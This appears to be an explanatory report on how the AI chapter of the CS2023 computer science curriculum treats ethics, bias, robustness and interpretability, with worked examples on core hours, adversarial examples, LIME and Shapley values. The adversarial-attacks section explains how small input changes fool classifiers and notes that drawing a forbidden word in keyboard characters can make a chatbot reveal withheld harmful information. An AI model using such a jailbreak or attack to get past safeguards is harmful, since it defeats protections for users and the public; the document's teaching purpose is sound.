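# AI safety, robustness and societal risk in the artificial intelligence section of Computer Science Curricula 2023

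## What the CS2023 guidelines are and how their core hours work

Computer Science Curricula 2023 (CS2023) is a model curriculum for undergraduate degrees in computer science. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE-CS), and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) issued it in January 2024. AAAI had no part in earlier editions. The curriculum lists the topics that every computer science graduate should know, the minimum classroom time for those topics, and further topics that a student might take up. Its chapter on artificial intelligence (AI) is the natural place to look for what future programmers should learn about the ways AI can fail or do harm.

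### Who issues the guidelines, and who has to follow them

ACM published the first guidelines of this kind in 1968 and revised them in 1978. IEEE-CS joined for the 1991 edition, and the two societies published further editions in 2001, 2008 (an interim revision) and 2013. Eric Eaton and Susan Epstein, who represented AAAI on the task force that wrote CS2023, write in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* that the guidelines are revised roughly every ten years and are used by research universities, liberal arts colleges and community colleges around the world.

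The task force had 94 members from 17 countries. *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024) describes a steering committee of 17 volunteers, each of whom led one subject and gathered a committee of experts for it. According to ACM, it endorsed the guidelines on 18 January 2024, IEEE-CS did so on 22 January and AAAI on 22 February.

The societies' guidelines are recommendations, and universities decide whether to follow them. A workbook from Computing in the Liberal Arts (2023) advises departments to settle their own identity and goals first and then read CS2023 with those in mind, because adopting it blindly would be neither practical nor useful.

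ABET, an American body that accredits degree programs, has criteria that are separate from CS2023, and a topic does not become part of them just because it is in CS2023. CSAB, the ABET member society that leads on computer science, explains that an accredited program must meet both ABET's general criteria and those for its own discipline. On 1 February 2025, after reviewing public comments, CSAB's board voted not to advance a set of proposed changes, including a requirement for substantial coverage of artificial intelligence. The computer science criteria were on the agenda again that October.

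In CS2023, "required" means that a department must teach the material if it wants its degree to match the guidelines.

### Areas, units and three levels of topic

The guidelines divide computer science into 17 knowledge areas, including Artificial Intelligence; Security; and Society, Ethics, and the Profession. The areas contain 162 knowledge units in total, 12 of them in AI, and each unit has a numbered list of topics and a list of learning outcomes. A department can spread one area over several courses or build one course from parts of several areas.

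CS2023 gives every topic one of three levels. CS Core topics are those every computer science graduate must know, and the task force expects every degree to cover all of them. KA (knowledge area) Core topics are for students who study an area in more depth. All other topics are Non-core, which means elective.

One topic in the AI area, "Ethics for Machine Learning", appears at all three levels and shows how they differ:

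- In the CS Core, students look at real data, real scenarios and case studies, and learn about bias in datasets, algorithms and evaluation, along with unintended consequences.
- In the KA Core, the case studies continue, and privacy, fairness, intellectual property and explainability join the list.
- In the Non-core version, students explore bias, privacy and fairness in depth, and also study trust and explainability.

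A student at a college that teaches only the CS Core would therefore meet biased data under this heading, but not explainability. (Explainability does come up elsewhere in the CS Core, in the unit on applications and societal impact.)

The three levels give departments a lot of choice. Kumar and colleagues compare a curriculum to a sunflower. The CS Core is the center, which every degree includes in full, and the KA Cores are petals, some of which a department fills in while leaving others nearly or entirely empty. The task force also expects a degree to include a considerable share of elective topics, but doesn't require any particular one. A department can therefore skip the AI area's entire KA Core and any of its Non-core topics and still fully follow CS2023. Kumar and colleagues ask readers to treat such a gap as a choice of focus, not a judgment of the topic's value.

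The guidelines allow this looseness because the core had grown from 280 hours in the 2001 edition to 308 in the 2013 edition (CS2013), and small programs struggle to fit it in. CS2023 sets its CS Core at 270 hours. The cut is smaller than it looks, because CS2013 let departments leave out up to a fifth of the topics in the second of its two core tiers, so its actual minimum was roughly 280 hours.

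### Core hours, and why the AI area has two totals

A core hour is one hour in the classroom, whatever the teaching method, and does not include practice after class. The committee for each area chose a skill level for each core topic (explain, apply, evaluate or develop) and then estimated how long it would take to teach the topic to that level, since teaching students to apply an idea usually takes longer than teaching them to explain it. In the summer of 2023, 182 educators answered surveys on whether every graduate needs each CS Core topic and at what level, and the committees used the answers to revise their lists.

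CS2023 assumes that a typical course meets for about 40 hours. The whole CS Core thus comes to a little under seven courses' worth of teaching. The AI area's part of it looks like this:

| Knowledge unit | CS Core hours counted under AI | CS Core hours counted under another area | CS Core hours in all | KA Core hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental Issues | 2 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Search | 2 | 3 (Algorithmic Foundations) | 5 | 6 |
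| Fundamental Knowledge Representation and Reasoning | 1 | 1 (Mathematical and Statistical Foundations) | 2 | 2 |
| Machine Learning | 4 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Applications and Societal Impact | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Seven other units, Non-core only | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 16 | 18 |

Kumar and colleagues give 12 CS Core hours for AI, while Eaton and Epstein give 16 for the same curriculum. The difference is four hours of material that AI shares with other areas. Three of these hours cover uninformed search, which includes methods such as breadth-first and depth-first search that try possibilities in a fixed order without information about where the answer lies. Students usually learn these methods in an algorithms course. The fourth hour covers basic probability, which is also part of the mathematics area. The official AI total excludes all four hours because they are already counted in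 the algorithms and mathematics rows, and counting them twice would push the sum for all 17 areas above 270.

The PDF edition of *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI, 2024) gives two different totals for the AI area's hours. A summary row near the back lists 12 hours, while the detailed table directly below it assigns 2, 5, 2, 4 and 3 hours to the five units, for a total of 16. A reader who misses the footnote about shared hours could easily take one of the totals for a mistake.

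The 12-hour figure is right for calculating the length of a degree, but 16 is better for estimating how much AI a graduate will have encountered. Eaton and Epstein use 16 hours to calculate that AI makes up 5.93% of the CS Core (16 divided by 270). With 12 hours the share would be 4.4%. The choice hardly matters for questions about ethics or safety, because the four disputed hours cover only search and probability. The unit on applications and societal impact (AI-SEP) has three CS Core hours on either count. Both sources give 18 hours for the KA Core.

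The Security area follows the same convention on a larger scale, with an official total of 6 CS Core hours and about 28 more drawn from other areas.

These tables don't show how much time each topic gets, because they assign hours to whole units. The Machine Learning unit has four CS Core hours for nine numbered topics, the ninth of which is ethics. The guidelines don't require an even split, which would give ethics about 27 minutes, so an instructor could spend five minutes on it or an hour. The hours are also minimums. Eaton and Epstein encourage departments with more room to exceed them, and ACM has agreed to consider increasing the AI core hours in the next edition.

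Kumar and colleagues write in the general introduction that core hours for social and ethical issues exist only in the area called Society, Ethics, and the Profession, and not in the matching units of other areas. This could mislead readers, because the AI area has three hours for AI-SEP and Security has one CS Core hour for its own unit of this kind. The hours table is the better guide for the AI area.

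### What to teach, but not how

Each unit ends with a list of learning outcomes, which are statements of what a student should be able to do. For Machine Learning, one of the seventeen is to take a real application and describe the ethical issues in the choice of data, algorithm and presentation of results. Kumar and colleagues renamed these lists "illustrative" learning outcomes to make clear that they are descriptive rather than prescriptive, and that a department can write others. The AI chapter also lists each unit's outcomes together and marks almost none of them as CS Core or KA Core. An outcome is therefore weak evidence that every student has to learn something, and the level of the topic behind it is much better evidence.

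The guidelines also let instructors choose their teaching methods and how to order and group topics. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023), a log of comments on a late draft of the AI chapter, gives an example. A reviewer wanted the ethics of data to appear under the topic of working with data. The AI subcommittee, the volunteers who wrote the chapter, agreed that the ethical issues were real but declined to move them. They replied that ethics already had its own entries in the same unit and that instructors were free to teach it alongside data.

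In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), Eaton, Dodds, Epstein and colleagues outline a general AI course of 38 hours, including 12 on machine learning and 9 on search. They would spread another 4 hours, on applications and societal impact, through the course. The task force calls such packages suggestive, and a department can ignore them without departing from the guidelines.

### Five kinds of concern about AI

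People who worry about AI worry about rather different things, and a course that deals with one of them may not touch the others.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data, or when an attacker has chosen them to fool it. For example, a car's camera that reads speed-limit signs reliably in summer may misread a sign that is half covered in snow or that a prankster has altered with a strip of tape.

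Interpretability covers methods for finding out why a model gives the outputs it does. CS2023 mostly calls this explainability. If a bank's software turns down a loan application, such a method might help the loan officer find out whether the applicant's debts or zip code led to the rejection.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. It can happen even when the system works as intended, such as when a scammer uses a voice generator to call a grandmother in her grandson's voice and ask for money.

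Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers and users intend. This is difficult because designers often have to train a system on something they can measure instead of what they want. For example, a video service that wants satisfied viewers might train its recommendation system to maximize minutes watched, and end up keeping people up late watching clips they later wish they had skipped.

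Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. A town could lose control in a smaller way if it handed its waterworks over to software and the engineers who knew the manual valves retired. If the software then went wrong, nobody would be left who could take over.

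## Ethics and societal impact in the published AI text

The AI chapter covers twelve knowledge units on pages 65 to 86 of the official report. A word search of the whole chapter, including its preamble, learning outcomes and suggested courses, returns no matches for "safety", "robust", "alignment", "misuse", "catastrophic" or "existential". A chapter that dealt directly with the more serious concerns about AI would probably contain at least some of these words.

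A search of *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a separate PDF of the chapter on a Georgetown University website, could miss four of the six words. The file has lost the letter "e" in some lines, so that "intelligence" comes out as "intllignc", and only "robust" and "catastrophic" have no "e". The official report by Kumar and colleagues doesn't have this fault, and its AI chapter contains none of the six words either.

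Some safety terms do appear in other chapters. The Operating Systems area has a unit called "Protection and Safety", and Kumar and colleagues mention "catastrophic failure" in their notes on teaching programming languages, using robotic surgery software as the example.

The search can only supplement a full reading, because a text can cover an idea without using the expected word. The AI chapter, for example, includes human oversight among its required topics and "failure modes" among its learning outcomes, and an instructor could teach either as a question of safety.

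The published text is good evidence of what the three societies recommend and at which level, but poor evidence of why. "Misuse" might be missing because the AI subcommittee decided against it, because its members thought the Security area would cover it, or because nobody brought it up. The guidelines also don't show whether any department teaches what they list. Drafts and reviewers' comments can help explain the recommendations, and syllabuses can help establish what departments teach.

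### One application and three kinds of bias

Most of the required material on ethics is in AI-SEP, the unit on applications and societal impact. SEP stands for Society, Ethics, and the Profession, which is also the name of a knowledge area. The CS Core of AI-SEP has three topics: an application of AI, generative models, and an overview of AI's impact on society.

Students follow at least one application of AI from beginning to end, in a field such as medicine, education or social media. They turn a real problem into one that an AI method can handle, which includes deciding what to do when the problem is vague. They check whether suitable data exist and clean the data they have. They look for bias in the dataset, the algorithm and the evaluation, and assess how the application would affect society. Eaton and Epstein expect the CS Core to cover only one application.

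The chapter does not define dataset, algorithmic or evaluation bias, but an example shows how people usually distinguish them. A hospital wants software that spots skin cancer in photographs. If nearly all the training photographs show pale skin, the dataset is biased. If the programmers then tune the software for the highest overall accuracy, it may do well on most patients at the expense of a small group, which is algorithmic bias. If the hospital also tests the software on pale-skinned patients, evaluation bias will produce an excellent score, and the doctors will not discover the problem until later.

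Much of the work on an application is ordinary engineering, such as framing a problem and filling in missing spreadsheet data. These skills are useful, but they are not ethics, and teaching them takes time from the same three hours.

### Generative models and their pitfalls

Deep generative models produce new text, pictures or other material, usually in response to a written request. The CS Core includes a high-level overview of two types: image generators and large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and write more of it. Students learn the uses and "shortcomings/pitfalls" of each.

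The examples are DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for images, and ChatGPT and Bard for text. The subcommittee marked them "as of 2023" and wrote in the preamble that instructors must keep up with advances and consider teaching them. An instructor who discusses only newer systems is therefore doing what the subcommittee wanted.

The chapter does not list the pitfalls, so an instructor could satisfy the guidelines by discussing chatbots that make up court cases, image generators that draw every nurse as a woman, or faked videos of politicians. The preamble mentions fake photographs and videos of real people, but only as an example of what the public can now make.

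### Six issues in six lines

The overview of AI's impact on society has six items:

- ethics
- fairness
- trust and explainability
- privacy and the use of training data
- human autonomy and oversight, with regulations and legal requirements
- sustainability

The CS Core describes each issue in only these few words. "Sustainability" could mean the electricity that data centers use or the use of AI to manage forests. Explainability is listed on the same line as trust, but elsewhere in the chapter it is also a technical topic.

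The item "Human autonomy and oversight/regulations/legal requirements" combines the most topics, and the slashes leave it unclear whether an instructor has to cover all of them or can choose. An instructor who spent the available time on a data protection law could reasonably claim to have taught the item, even if the class never discussed who should be able to overrule an AI system.

All six items point to matching units in the Society, Ethics, and the Profession (SEP) area. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) explains that a topic appearing in two areas typically gets a different perspective in each, and that SEP is the main area for topics of this kind. SEP has 18 CS Core hours of its own, so students may spend much more time on privacy or fairness than the AI hours suggest, though some of that time may have little to do with AI.

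### What the KA Core adds

The KA Core of AI-SEP also has three hours. In it, students take at least one more application, from a different field, through the same steps of framing, data, bias and societal implications.

Students also learn more about how generative models work, including attention, the mechanism used to determine which parts of a model's input are relevant to each other. Another new topic is "foundational models", the chapter's term for large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. As part of this topic, students discuss the benefits and problems of training on very large datasets.

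The KA Core then repeats the six societal issues word for word, changing only the heading from "overview" to "analysis and discussion". A student who takes it should therefore study issues such as fairness or oversight in more depth, but it adds no new issues. AI-SEP has no Non-core topics, so the unit has no further suggestions for an instructor with more than six hours to fill.

### What students should be able to do

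Kumar and colleagues set the skill levels for AI-SEP at "Explain" and "Evaluate". According to ACM, "Explain" covers verbs such as describe, discuss and summarize, and "Evaluate" covers compare, criticize, assess and recommend. The unit does not use the two more practical levels, "Apply" and "Develop", although most core topics in the search unit do. A graduate could therefore meet the recommendation by writing a good critique of a biased hiring program without ever having measured or reduced bias in a real one. However, the levels are recommendations, and an instructor may aim higher.

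AI-SEP has three illustrative learning outcomes:

1. Given a real problem, formulate an AI solution, including the data, the technique and the way to evaluate it.
2. Analyze the impact on society of one or more real applications, identifying issues of ethics, fairness, bias, trust and explainability.
3. Describe some ways in which current generative models fail, and how those failures could affect their use in an application.

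Only the outcome on societal impact mentions ethics. A reviewer of a late draft complained about this. In ACM's log of comments, the subcommittee replied that ethics should inform all three outcomes and that it hoped students would raise ethical and societal problems without a prompt. That hope is reasonable for a good class, but the published chapter doesn't mention it, so an instructor who has only the chapter could grade a proposed AI solution entirely on its technical merits.

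The outcome on societal impact also omits three of the six required issues: privacy, human oversight and sustainability. An instructor who wrote an exam from the outcomes alone could skip them.

Kumar and colleagues also provide sample tasks like those a graduate might do at work, and three of them deal with these subjects. One is to write an essay on the effects of biased data and how to reduce them, and another is to explain the pitfalls of generative models. The most practical is to critique a deployed machine learning model for possible bias "and correct the issues". They list only the skill level "Explain" for this task, though correcting a model surely takes more than explaining.

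### Ethics elsewhere in the AI chapter

Four other units have topics on ethics or societal impact. Two of them are partly required.

AI-Introduction, the unit on fundamental issues, ends its CS Core with an overview of AI's applications, growth and impact, which it lists as "economic, societal, ethics". The KA Core version covers the same topics in more depth and adds security, though the summary table at the back of the official report leaves security out. None of the unit's four learning outcomes mentions ethics. A reviewer proposed adding ethical issues to the outcome on describing the characteristics of a problem. According to ACM's log, the subcommittee declined because the same abstract problem could arise in a video game or in real life, with very different ethical consequences. It preferred to address ethics where students study a particular application.

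The machine learning unit, AI-ML, has an ethics topic that runs through all three levels. Two other topics in its CS Core also bear on ethics, though less obviously. Under evaluation, students learn why it is important to understand what a model is doing, where it falls short and what its decisions imply. Under working with data, they learn about the pitfalls of preprocessing. For example, a bank that deletes every loan application with a blank employment field may remove most self-employed applicants from its data.

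The other two units, on agents and on robotics, are entirely elective. The agents unit includes the ethics and regulation of AI systems that interact with people. The robotics unit has the chapter's most specific list of ethical and societal issues: effects on the economy and the right to work, privacy, liability, autonomous weapons, and human oversight and control.

That leaves seven units with no topic on ethics, including natural language processing and computer vision, even though automatic translation and face recognition raise obvious ethical questions. Eaton and Epstein describe the material in AI-SEP as spanning all the AI units, and they say that most societal and ethical issues apply to every one of them. On that view, the vision unit needs no list of its own because an instructor who teaches computer vision should bring in AI-SEP, though this depends on the instructor remembering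 to consult it.

After the twelve units, the chapter lists professional dispositions, which are attitudes that employers look for and that ACM describes as malleable. The AI area has four, of which "Responsible" bears most directly on ethics. Its description calls for students to understand what AI work means for society and to make responsible choices about when and how to use AI techniques. The word "when" leaves room for deciding not to use AI at all. The description of "Inventive" also mentions balancing an application's requirements against societal and ethical issues. However, dispositions have no classroom hours or topics attached to them.

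### Teaching ethics alongside the methods

At the start of AI-SEP, the subcommittee sees substantial benefit in studying applications and ethics alongside the methods they apply to, instead of covering ethics in a separate class session. In its example, students might learn how decision trees work (these are simple models that reach an answer through a series of questions), use one to decide how to allocate land, and then assess the social, environmental and ethical implications of doing so.

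This advice is unusually direct for a group that otherwise leaves teaching methods to instructors, but it is softer than a requirement, since the note says "whenever possible". Eaton and Epstein put it more strongly in their own paper, writing that the guidelines "insist" on students learning about societal and ethical issues in the context of applications.

The Algorithmic Foundations area assigns no separate hours to its SEP unit, and Kumar and colleagues expect instructors to address societal implications in some manner during every lecture hour. AI-SEP has three hours of its own, which gives departments a number to plan with. But once an instructor spreads those hours through a course in segments of five or ten minutes, it is hard to check whether they add up to three. Classroom studies would be needed to show whether students learn more this way.

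### How far three hours go

AI-SEP has three CS Core hours, which is 25% of the 12 hours that count under AI, or 19% of the 16 hours when shared material is included. Only machine learning has more hours that count under AI alone. But AI-SEP's three hours are 1.1% of the 270 hours in the whole CS Core.

Required units other than AI-SEP also cover ethics. If instructors divided each unit's time evenly among its numbered topics, the impact topic in AI-Introduction would get 20 minutes and the ethics topic in AI-ML about 27. Adding these to AI-SEP's hours gives a total of roughly three and three-quarter hours, or 1.4% of the CS Core. This estimate is rough, partly because some of AI-SEP is technical.

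The subcommittee also suggests four courses that a department could build from the AI area, and AI-SEP takes up a smaller share of each of them than it does of the CS Core's AI hours:

| Suggested course | Total hours | AI-SEP hours | AI-SEP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | 38 | 4 | 10.5% |
| Machine Learning | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |
| Robotics | 42 | 3 | 7.1% |
| Introduction to Data Science | 44 | 3 | 6.8% |

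The shares for robotics and data science are a little misleading. The subcommittee points out that robotics is already a huge application, so the three hours in the robotics course should go to societal impact and specific uses of robots. Robotics students may well spend more time on societal questions than students in the general AI course, who also need an introduction to applications. The data science course has two further hours on responsible visualization, two on where data come from, and two on privacy and the protection of personal information.

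The general AI course gives AI-SEP only four hours, although the unit's CS Core and KA Core together require six. Every other core unit in the course gets more time than its two cores require, counting only the hours that belong to AI. Machine learning gets 12 hours for a minimum of 10, and search gets 9 for a minimum of 8. The course also includes five hours of elective material on probability.

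There could be good reasons for this shortfall. Students may already have covered the CS Core in an earlier course, in which case four hours is enough for the remaining three hours of material. The subcommittee also wants AI-SEP spread throughout the course, so some of it may be taught in hours counted as machine learning. A department that relies on this one course for both cores would still need to find the missing two hours.

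To see what three hours can hold, suppose an instructor chooses software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments at a clinic, so that the receptionist can double-book those slots. The instructor spends an hour on this application, an hour on generative models and an hour on the six issues. One way of dividing the time would be:

| Part of AI-SEP | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Framing the problem and cleaning the clinic's data | 25 |
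| Bias in the data, the algorithm and the evaluation | 20 |
| The software's effects on patients and society | 15 |
| Image generators, their uses and pitfalls | 25 |
| Large language models, their uses and pitfalls | 35 |
| Ethics | 10 |
| Fairness | 10 |
| Trust and explainability | 10 |
| Privacy and training data | 10 |
| Human autonomy, oversight, regulation and law | 10 |
| Sustainability | 10 |
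| Total | 180 |

Bias, societal effects and the six issues take up 95 of the 180 minutes, and some of the hour on generative models would also cover their pitfalls. But each of the six issues gets only ten minutes, which is enough to define fairness, give an example and perhaps take a question or two. Human oversight gets even less time, because its ten minutes also have to cover regulation and the law. Kumar and colleagues write elsewhere in the report that educators should make sure all students are "well-versed" in the ethical and societal side of AI, but an hour seems too short for anyone to become well-versed in six subjects.

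The plan looks better if the instructor follows the subcommittee's note and teaches the issues through the application. Patients without a car may miss more appointments, so the software would double-book them more often and they would wait longer. Discussing this would count toward both bias and fairness, which together have 30 minutes in the table. The clinic's records raise privacy questions. The class could also ask whether the receptionist can see why the software flagged a patient and whether she can overrule it.

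Sustainability has little to do with missed appointments, so it would still get ten minutes at most. With the subcommittee's own example of land use, sustainability could fill much of the hour and privacy might hardly come up. Because the CS Core requires only one application, the instructor's choice of example largely determines which of the six issues students study in any depth.

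## Robustness and interpretability in the published AI text

The AI chapter never uses the word "robust", but it requires students to learn how to test a model. Most of this material is in the CS Core of AI-ML, the machine learning unit. Students learn to divide their data into a training set, a validation set for adjusting the model's settings, and a test set that they hold back until the end. They also learn about overfitting, which is when a model fits quirks of its training data instead of patterns that hold more widely.

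ACM (2024) sets the skill levels "Explain" and "Evaluate" for these topics and for the required ones on bias and a model's shortcomings, so a graduate should be able to describe a test and judge someone else's. One illustrative learning outcome in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is to explain how an evaluation can go wrong and lead to inaccurate reports of a model's performance.

### What a held-out test measures

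Programmers usually make a test set by shuffling their data and setting some aside. The test set then has different examples from the training set but otherwise resembles it. This method catches overfitting because a model that has memorized its training examples will do badly on the test set. But a model that has learned a pattern found only in this collection of data will still do well.

Suppose a supermarket trains a checkout camera to tell peaches from nectarines. In all the training photographs, the peaches are in wooden crates and the nectarines are in plastic trays, so the model learns to recognize the containers. The held-out photographs show the same crates and trays, so the test score is excellent. When the supplier switches both fruits to cardboard boxes, the camera does little better than chance.

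The more advanced topics don't fix this. The KA Core adds cross-validation, which repeats the split so that every example is used for testing. A Non-core item adds stratification, which keeps the proportions of different kinds of example the same in each part. Both make the estimate steadier, but every test photograph still shows a crate or a tray.

No topic in the AI chapter includes the term "distribution shift", the usual name for a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

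### One model, three scores

The data can shift without anything new appearing in them, because a change in proportions is enough. Imagine a phone app that identifies birds from their songs. It is right 98% of the time on recordings from quiet woods (group A) and 68% of the time on recordings made beside busy roads (group B). Its overall accuracy depends on how many recordings come from each place:

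| Quiet woods | Busy roads | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 68 | 83% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 68 | 71% |

If the developers' data came mostly from the woods, they would measure 95% accuracy and release the app. As it became popular in cities, its accuracy would fall to 83% or lower, although the model had not changed.

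The original test data could have exposed the problem. Out of 1,000 recordings, the app would get 18 of the 900 from the woods wrong and 32 of the 100 from the roads, so a tenth of the data caused almost two-thirds of the mistakes. Reporting the two accuracies separately would have revealed this, and an instructor could teach that in five minutes. The confusion matrix, a KA Core topic, would not have helped much, because it shows which birds the app mistakes for which others but not where each recording was made.

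The closest required topic is evaluation bias, and an instructor could reasonably teach the bird example under that heading. But evaluation bias suggests that the test was unfair from the start. The app's test may have been fair on the day of release, when nine out of ten users lived near quiet woods. Splitting the score by group also works only for groups in the test set, so it can't show how well the app handles recordings from a windy beach if the set has none.

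Developers can address some of this by measuring accuracy after release, but the chapter has no topic on monitoring a model in use. The case for monitoring has become stronger, at least in security. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a mathematical proof supporting continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

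It would also help if a model could recognize unfamiliar inputs and decline to answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, describes detecting such inputs as an important challenge. It cites a result showing theoretical limits to detection when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap.

The elective robotics unit comes closer to addressing robustness than the required material does. It covers uncertain sensor data, and one of its learning outcomes is to describe strategies for reducing that uncertainty. A robotics student might therefore learn what a delivery robot should do when rain covers its camera.

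### Inputs chosen to fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, write the attacker's task as an optimization problem:

minimize ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here x is the original input, such as a photograph, and δ is the change the attacker makes to it. C is the classifier, and ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. The attacker wants the smallest change that makes the classifier give a different answer. The last condition keeps each of the n input values, such as the brightness of a pixel, between 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid picture.

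A simplified model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each of a photograph's 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "speed limit". One photograph of a stop sign scores 0.8.

The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but there are 10,000 of them, so the total falls by 1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2. The model now classifies the image as a speed limit sign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.01, so testing the model on grainy photographs would not reveal this weakness.

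Deep networks are more complicated, but an attacker who has a copy of one can calculate which way to change each pixel. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro point out that this is nearly the same calculation as training. In training, the programmer works out how the error changes with the model's parameters and adjusts them to reduce it, while the attacker works out how the error changes with the input and adjusts the input to increase it. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, is already in the KA Core, so students who take it have most of what they need to understand the attack.

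Attackers can also work without a copy of the model by sending it inputs and observing its answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Other researchers have fooled road sign classifiers with black and white stickers and face recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames. If an attacker draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, a chatbot may give harmful information that it would otherwise withhold.

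Real attackers are often less sophisticated. In the second half of 2020, the identity verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. An instructor could teach these cases in the CS Core without any mathematics.

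### Chess opponents and dueling networks

The AI chapter uses the word "adversarial", but for other subjects. It first appears in the search unit, where the KA Core includes two-player adversarial games. Students learn minimax, which chooses each move by assuming that the opponent will make the best reply. Thinking about a clever opponent is good preparation for thinking about attackers, but a chess opponent has to follow the rules and can't alter what the other player sees.

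The other use is in a Non-core item in the machine learning unit, "Adversarial training and generative adversarial networks". A generative adversarial network is a pair of models that train against each other. For example, one makes fake images while the other tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve. "Adversarial training" can refer to this contest or to a defense in which programmers create adversarial examples during training and give them to the model with the correct labels. The item's wording suggests the contest, though an instructor could teach the defense.

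Adversarial training is one of three defenses that Vassilev and colleagues consider the most promising. Another is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. The third is formal verification, which proves mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter the output, though it is hard to apply to large networks. All three have drawbacks. Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and greater robustness can also conflict with guarantees of fairness. Earlier defenses have often failed. One pair of researchers bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another team defeated 13 defenses.

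This record may be a good reason to keep the defenses out of a short required core, but it is a weaker reason to leave out the attacks. A programmer who knows about the attacks but has no reliable fix can still decide not to rely on a camera alone to unlock a front door.

### Where interpretability appears

Interpretability has a clearer place in the chapter than robustness does, and it appears at all three levels:

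| Item | Unit | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of understanding what a model is doing | AI-ML | CS Core |
| Trust and explainability, as a societal issue | AI-SEP | CS Core, then KA Core |
| Visualization of the features that deep networks learn | AI-ML | KA Core |
| Explainability, as part of ethics | AI-ML | KA Core |
| Feature importance, such as LIME and Shapley values | AI-ML | Non-core |
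| Interpretable models and representations | AI-ML | Non-core |
| Trust and explainability, as part of ethics | AI-ML | Non-core |

Under the curriculum, every graduate should learn that understanding a model matters and should discuss explainability as a societal issue, but the best-known methods for explaining a prediction are elective. A student could write a thoughtful essay on why a bank should explain its decisions without knowing how to produce such an explanation.

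The CS Core includes one practical kind of interpretability without calling it that. Students learn a simple method such as linear regression or decision trees, and anyone can follow a small decision tree from the first question to the answer. If a veterinary clinic's tree checks whether a dog is over ten and then whether it has stopped eating, the vet can see exactly why those answers led to a recommended blood test. An instructor could point out that people can't trace a large neural network's output this easily.

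ACM lists the KA Core item on visualization among topics with the skill levels "Apply", "Develop" and "Evaluate", so it may require students to make visualizations themselves. Explainability, listed under ethics, has only "Explain" and "Evaluate". The suggested machine learning course goes further than either core, since its objective is that students can explain how to interpret the models they build. Meeting this objective would probably require teaching some of the elective methods.

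### How LIME works

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single prediction by testing how small changes to the input affect it. It works with almost any model.

For example, a spam filter has blocked an email from a dentist offering "free whitening" with the next cleaning. To find out why, LIME would:

1. make many copies of the email, each with different words missing
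2. run the filter on every copy and record the probability of spam
3. give more weight to the copies that are most like the original
4. fit a simple model to the results, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount
5. report the amounts for the most important words.

If "free" has a large positive amount, the word was probably a major reason the email was blocked. The explanation is local, so it applies to this email and others very like it. The same word might hardly matter in an email about a free afternoon.

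The result depends on choices that the user may not notice, such as how many words to remove and how to measure similarity. Two runs can also give different scores because LIME chooses which words to remove at random. And an email with half its words missing is unlike a normal email, so the filter's output for it may reveal little about how the filter handles normal ones.

### Working out a Shapley value

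The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In machine learning, the members are parts of the input, and the earnings are the change in the model's output.

Take the dentist's email again, and let A be the word "free" and B the word "whitening". Write v for the probability of spam that the filter gives when only certain of these words are present:

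- v(none) = 0.2
- v(A) = 0.5
- v(B) = 0.3
- v(AB) = 0.8

Together the two words raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, so there is 0.6 to divide between them. Measuring each word's share by removing it from the full email gives too large a total. Removing "free" lowers the probability by 0.5 and removing "whitening" lowers it by 0.3, which adds up to 0.8. The two words raise the probability more together than the sum of what each adds alone, and this method counts the extra increase twice.

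Shapley's solution is to add the words one at a time in every possible order and take the average:

| Order | Added by "free" | Added by "whitening" |
|---|---|---|
| "free", then "whitening" | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| "whitening", then "free" | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

"Free" gets 0.4 and "whitening" gets 0.2, which add up to 0.6. LIME would give the same scores here if it weighted all four versions of the email equally, but it gives more weight to versions close to the original, so its scores usually differ.

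Two words have only two possible orders, but ten words have 3,628,800, so software normally estimates Shapley values from a sample of orders. Someone also has to decide how to represent a missing word, because deleting "free" can give different probabilities, and therefore different Shapley values, than replacing it with "discounted".

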